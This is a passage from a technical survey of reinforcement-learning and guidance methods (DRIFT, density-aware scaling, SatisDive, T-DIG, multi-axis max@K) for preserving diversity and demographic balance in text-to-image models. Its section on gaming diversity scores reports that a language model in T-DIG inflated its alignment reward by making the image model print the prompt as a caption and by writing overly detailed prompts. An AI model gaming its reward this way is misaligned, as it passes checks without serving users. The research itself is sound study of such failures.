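| Weak Guidance | 0.738 | 0.612 | 0.733 | 0.156 |
| GRPO, single images | 0.521 | 0.285 | 0.769 | 0.218 |
| GRPO, category counts | 0.561 | 0.385 | 0.784 | 0.222 |
| Multi-axis max@K | 0.771 | 0.644 | 0.793 | 0.225 |

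Weak Guidance came close in balance, but its prompt alignment fell by about 30 per cent. Multi-axis max@K showed no measured loss of quality, though that evidence is incomplete because no people judged the images and PickScore is itself socially biased.

According to FairFace, the share of White people fell from 57 to 27 per cent, while the share of Black people rose only from 3 to 8 per cent. Balance within single prompts improved less than the overall score suggests. The share of occupations whose 16 images included all five categories rose from 9 to 19 per cent, compared with the 86 per cent expected if the generator chose each category with equal probability.

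The trained model's batches contained 3.7 different categories on average. If every occupation had followed the overall shares, the average would have been about 4.6, so the occupations must differ. Part of the overall balance comes from some occupations leaning towards one group and others towards another. Onoda and colleagues do not give the shares for each of the 200 occupations, so it is unclear whether these leanings follow stereotypes. Training used prompts without occupations, so it did not balance any occupation directly.

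The gains also depended on the prompt's wording. With three other phrasings, such as "a professional headshot of", the FairFace score rose by about 0.11 instead of 0.28. On FLUX.1-dev, racial balance improved from 0.387 to 0.581, but training on gender did not transfer to occupations. The model generated women in 91 per cent of a sample of the training images and men in 65 per cent of the occupation images, so training pushed it towards men when the test required more women. The male share of the occupation images stayed at 65 per cent. Training on a separate set of occupations improved gender balance from 0.705 to 0.795.

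### DRIFT: staying different from the rest of the group

Multi-axis max@K needs a classifier for every attribute, and some kinds of variety are hard to list in advance. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces DRIFT, which doesn't require such a list. It changes how GRPO selects training images, presents the prompt and calculates the reward.

For a training group of $G$ images, DRIFT generates $2G$ candidates and measures the distances between them with DreamSim. It finds the image whose $G-1$ nearest neighbours are closest to it, and trains on that image and those neighbours. This discards the most unusual half of the candidates, even though DRIFT is meant to preserve variety.

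The paper's explanation is that groups of similar images contain fewer of the extreme rewards that sharpen the model's distribution too quickly. This can't be the whole reason, because GRPO's normalisation gives a narrow range of rewards as much weight as a wide one. A better explanation, which the experiments do not test, may be that training does not directly penalise the discarded images. Suppose 12 of 16 candidates are glossy and four are plain, and the glossy ones score higher. Training on all 16 would make the plain images less probable. If the selected eight are all glossy, the update only compares glossy images with one another and does not directly make the plain ones less probable. The drawback is that DRIFT also discards unusual images with high rewards.

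The selection itself seems to help. In an ablation on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 16 candidates per prompt, training on the eight selected images gave an average DreamSim diversity of 0.582 and a normalised PickScore of 0.730, compared with 0.468 and 0.536 for training on all 16. At similar rewards, selecting similar images gave 9 to 31 per cent more diversity than selecting the most dissimilar ones, depending on the measure. Generating and comparing the extra candidates made training about 28 per cent slower.

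The second change adds random noise to the numerical encoding of the prompt, so that the images in a group are generated from slightly different encodings. The noise is strongest in the early denoising steps, which set the composition, and fades before the model draws fine detail. Adding the noise during training raised diversity by 3 to 15 per cent at similar rewards, but adding it only during testing made no noticeable difference.

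The last change adds a diversity bonus. For each image, it is the average squared distance from the other images in its group:

$$d(x_i)=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\big\|\mathcal E(x_i)-\mathcal E(x_j)\big\|^2$$

Here $\mathcal E$ is the DreamSim encoding. DRIFT normalises the preference reward and the bonus separately within the group, then adds λ times the diversity advantage to the preference advantage. The experiments use λ = 0.5 or 0.6.

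Liu and colleagues say that the bonus leaves the best model unchanged, because they derive it from potential-based reward shaping, which adds rewards along the way that cancel out by the end. DRIFT's added rewards instead add up to the diversity of the finished image multiplied by a constant, λ. If λ is 0.5, an image with a reward of 0.7 and a diversity of 1 beats one with a reward of 0.8 and a diversity of 0. The bonus therefore changes which outputs are best, and it has to if it is meant to preserve variety at the optimum.

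Normalising the two rewards separately limits what the diversity bonus can do. Suppose a group has six identical glossy images and two identical plain ones, and gloss has the higher preference score. The preference advantages are +0.58 for each glossy image and −1.73 for each plain one, and the diversity advantages are exactly the reverse. With λ at 0.5, the totals are +0.29 and −0.87, so in this simple case the bonus halves the speed at which the plain style becomes rarer but does not stop the collapse. Real groups also vary within each style.

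### DRIFT and DiverseGRPO in the same tests

DiverseGRPO, another 2026 method, also changes GRPO to preserve variety. Liu and colleagues describe it as grouping similar images with spectral clustering and applying a stronger KL penalty in the early stages. They compared it with DRIFT using PickScore, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as the training reward. The diversity figures are average squared DreamSim distances between 40 images from the same prompt.

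| Training | Reward, SD 1.5 | Diversity, SD 1.5 | Reward, SD 3.5 Medium | Diversity, SD 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| GRPO | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| DRIFT | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.47 |

DRIFT gave higher rewards and more diversity than either version of GRPO, though DiverseGRPO had the higher Vendi score (48.7 against 45.9) on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPS v2 as the reward. DRIFT's lead over DiverseGRPO was large on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but modest on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

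DRIFT still lost about a quarter of the original diversity on both models. Recall, another measure, estimates the share of the original model's images that still have a close counterpart among the new ones. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on PickScore, recall was 7 per cent with GRPO and 17 per cent with DRIFT, a large relative improvement, though most of the original range was still lost.

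The training for Stable Diffusion 1.5 used prompts about only 45 animals. DRIFT's developers also ran all the competing methods. Because DRIFT trained directly on the DreamSim distances in the table, the other diversity measures are useful checks, and most of them also favour DRIFT. In a separate ablation, the full method did better than versions with some components removed.

### Aiming for a share in proportion to reward

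Density-aware reward scaling changes the target itself. Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, want each kind of output to appear in proportion to its reward. This extends the earlier idea of dividing a reward by the outcome's probability. Two generated images are almost never identical, so the method instead measures how crowded the area around each image is:

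$$\rho_i=\sum_{j=1}^{G}\exp\left(-\frac{\|y_i-y_j\|^2}{2h^2}\right),\qquad \tilde R_i=\frac{R_i}{\rho_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is the image's encoding by DINOv2, a pretrained vision network, and $h$ sets how close another image must be to count as a neighbour. If three near-copies and one unrelated image each have a reward of 1, the copies get about 1/3 each and the unrelated image keeps its full reward. Common outputs are sampled more often, so they count more, and in theory dividing by their density cancels this advantage.

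The first test of the method was a navigation task with four equally rewarding areas. Ordinary GRPO sent every path to one area, while the density-aware version sent between 23.6 and 25.8 per cent to each. Its average reward was lower, at 4.59 against 6.96, partly because it also covered the less rewarding ground around each peak, as the target requires.

The image experiment trained a small language model to rewrite prompts, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 stayed fixed. It can therefore show whether varied prompts produce varied images, but not whether density scaling would keep an image model from collapsing during training. One reward combined agreement with the prompt and an aesthetic score. The other gave 1 to any image whose CLIP similarity to the original prompt exceeded 0.2 and 0 to the rest. The table shows results for everyday photo captions with Qwen3-0.6B as the rewriter.

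| Rewriter's reward | Training | Vendi score | Match with prompt (CLIP) | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriter | – | 8.60 | 0.27 | 21.53 |
| Agreement and aesthetics | GRPO | 8.76 | 0.24 | 20.92 |
| Agreement and aesthetics | Density-aware | 13.04 | 0.24 | 20.80 |
| Agreement above 0.2 | GRPO | 9.47 | 0.26 | 21.24 |
| Agreement above 0.2 | Density-aware | 20.13 | 0.22 | 20.34 |

With the combined reward, variety rose with little further loss, although images from both trained rewriters matched the original prompt less well than those from Stable Diffusion without a rewriter. With the threshold reward, the Vendi score more than doubled, but agreement fell most of the way to the minimum. If PickScore is read as a Bradley–Terry score, its drop of 0.90 means that people would prefer the ordinary GRPO images in about 71 per cent of comparisons, although Shekhawat and colleagues describe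 fidelity as largely preserved.

Above the threshold, the reward does not increase when the rewriter stays closer to the prompt, and moving away from it gives the images more room to differ. In the tests of different neighbourhood sizes, CLIP agreement likewise fell from 0.26 to 0.23 as the Vendi score rose from 10.0 to 19.8. When a still larger neighbourhood reduced the Vendi score to 12.1, agreement recovered to 0.25.

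### A minimum reward for every image

Adding a diversity bonus to a set's total reward also lets a bad image make up for its low reward by being unusual. Three images with a reward of 1.4 each and one with −0.4 total 3.8, while four images with 0.9 each total 3.6. The first set has a higher total reward and may also be more varied, even though one of its images is useless.

*Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (Zhai, Kasa and colleagues, 2026) instead requires every image in a set to reach a minimum reward and the set as a whole to reach a minimum diversity. It measures reward by the worst image in each set, averaged over prompts. In the example, the two sets score −0.4 and 0.9.

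Their method, SatisDive, works during generation and leaves the image model's weights unchanged. It generates four images together and repeatedly estimates what each will look like when finished. It pushes low-reward images towards a higher reward and high-reward images away from one another. In the second half of generation, if an image still seems unlikely to catch up, SatisDive replaces it with a copy of a better one. It then relies on fresh noise and the pressure for diversity to separate the two copies.

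A toy experiment replaced images with points on a plane that had several high-reward regions. DAS, which steers generation towards high rewards, put all four points above the minimum reward but in the same region. NegToMe, which pushes images apart without using a reward, spread the points out but left them all below the minimum. SatisDive put all four above it in different regions. These are selected examples, but over 200 runs DAS also had the highest worst-point reward and the lowest diversity, while NegToMe had the lowest worst-point reward and the highest diversity.

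On real images, the main comparison is with FK steering, which repeatedly replaces low-reward candidates with copies of high-reward ones. At equal DreamSim diversity, SatisDive's worst image had a higher reward than FK steering's throughout the range that both methods covered. The gap was up to 0.43 on FLUX.1-dev, measured by HPSv3, and up to 0.70 on SANA-1.6B, measured by ImageReward.

During generation, SatisDive sets the minimum reward at the highest reward in the set minus a tolerance, so four equally poor images would all pass. When evaluating the results, Zhai and colleagues instead use a fixed minimum, the original model's median reward. They also prove that raising the minimum can only reduce diversity, but the proof covers only measures that always fall when some kinds of image are removed. It doesn't cover average distance, which can rise if a stricter minimum removes a large cluster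 of similar portraits.

### How a diversity score can be gamed

A model could earn a diversity reward in several ways without giving users a better choice of images. In the colour experiment, Onoda and colleagues multiplied every colour score by PickScore to discourage poor, oversaturated images. DRIFT caps its bonus because noisy, off-target images can look very different from the rest of the group. But the cap applies equally to useful variety and mistakes, so a moderately irrelevant image can still earn a bonus.

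T-DIG has the most complete set of safeguards. Because its language model writes all four prompts together, one reward can cover the whole set without dividing the credit among images. The reward measures variety in the attribute that the user named, then subtracts penalties:

$$r=D_a-\lambda L_{\text{align}}-\mu L_{\text{length}}-\eta L_{\text{pref}}$$

$D_a$ is a Vendi score rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It uses TPIPS, a vision-language model trained on human judgements of how similar images are in an aspect described in words. The alignment penalty applies when an image matches the original prompt less well than the image model's ordinary outputs do. Each prompt therefore has its own standard, which prevents the decline towards a fixed threshold seen with density scaling.

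Khanuja and colleagues added the other two penalties to prevent specific ways of gaming the reward. One limits prompt length, because without it the language model wrote overly detailed prompts that also changed things the user had not asked to vary. The language model could also raise the alignment score by having the image model print the original prompt as a caption in the picture. HPSv3 tends to score such pictures lower, so the second penalty applies when the HPSv3 score falls below its usual level for the prompt. When T-DIG edits existing images, a further penalty discourages replacing the whole picture to make one requested change.

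The comparison with CADS shows that images can vary a lot in ways the user didn't ask for. CADS came close to T-DIG on general measures of variety and sometimes exceeded it, but it gained less variety in the requested attribute: 0.08 to 0.17 over ordinary sampling, compared with 0.14 to 0.26 for T-DIG. A general measure may give a high score to images of the same dog breed in four different parks, even though they are of little use to someone who asked for different breeds.

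Naming the attributes removes most of this problem, but training can then overfit to the classifier. When Onoda and colleagues increased the set size from 5 to 13, the Fairness Score from CLIP, which supplied the training reward, rose from 0.664 to 0.703, while the FairFace score fell slightly, from 0.773 to 0.759. This may be an early sign of overfitting. CLIP had also labelled 212 of 500 real White faces as Latino, and a model could exploit such errors. These errors do not explain the main result, though, because the Fairness Score still rose from 0.284 to 0.695 when the researchers counted only images on which all three classifiers agreed.

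### Who chooses the variety, and whether people want it

In multi-axis max@K, the developer chooses the axes. The racial categories in the experiment leave out Middle Eastern, Indigenous and multiracial people, and the gender categories leave out non-binary people. The developer can aim for unequal shares by weighting the axes differently, but the weights needed depend on the set size. To make 30 per cent of doctors women, the weight on women would have to be 43 per cent of the weight on men with sets of two, and about 0.05 per cent with sets of ten.

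In DRIFT, density scaling and SatisDive, an image encoder determines which differences count as variety. These methods are therefore unlikely to correct a population-level gender bias unless the encoder or the reward is sensitive to gender.

T-DIG lets each user choose, although a vision-language model suggests attributes and may influence what people ask for. It is also the only one of these methods with substantial evidence from human raters. However, those raters judged variety, and people often did not favour variety when choosing pictures for a presentation. A fair test of these methods would measure whether people choosing an image for their own task were more likely to find one they wanted to use in the more varied set.
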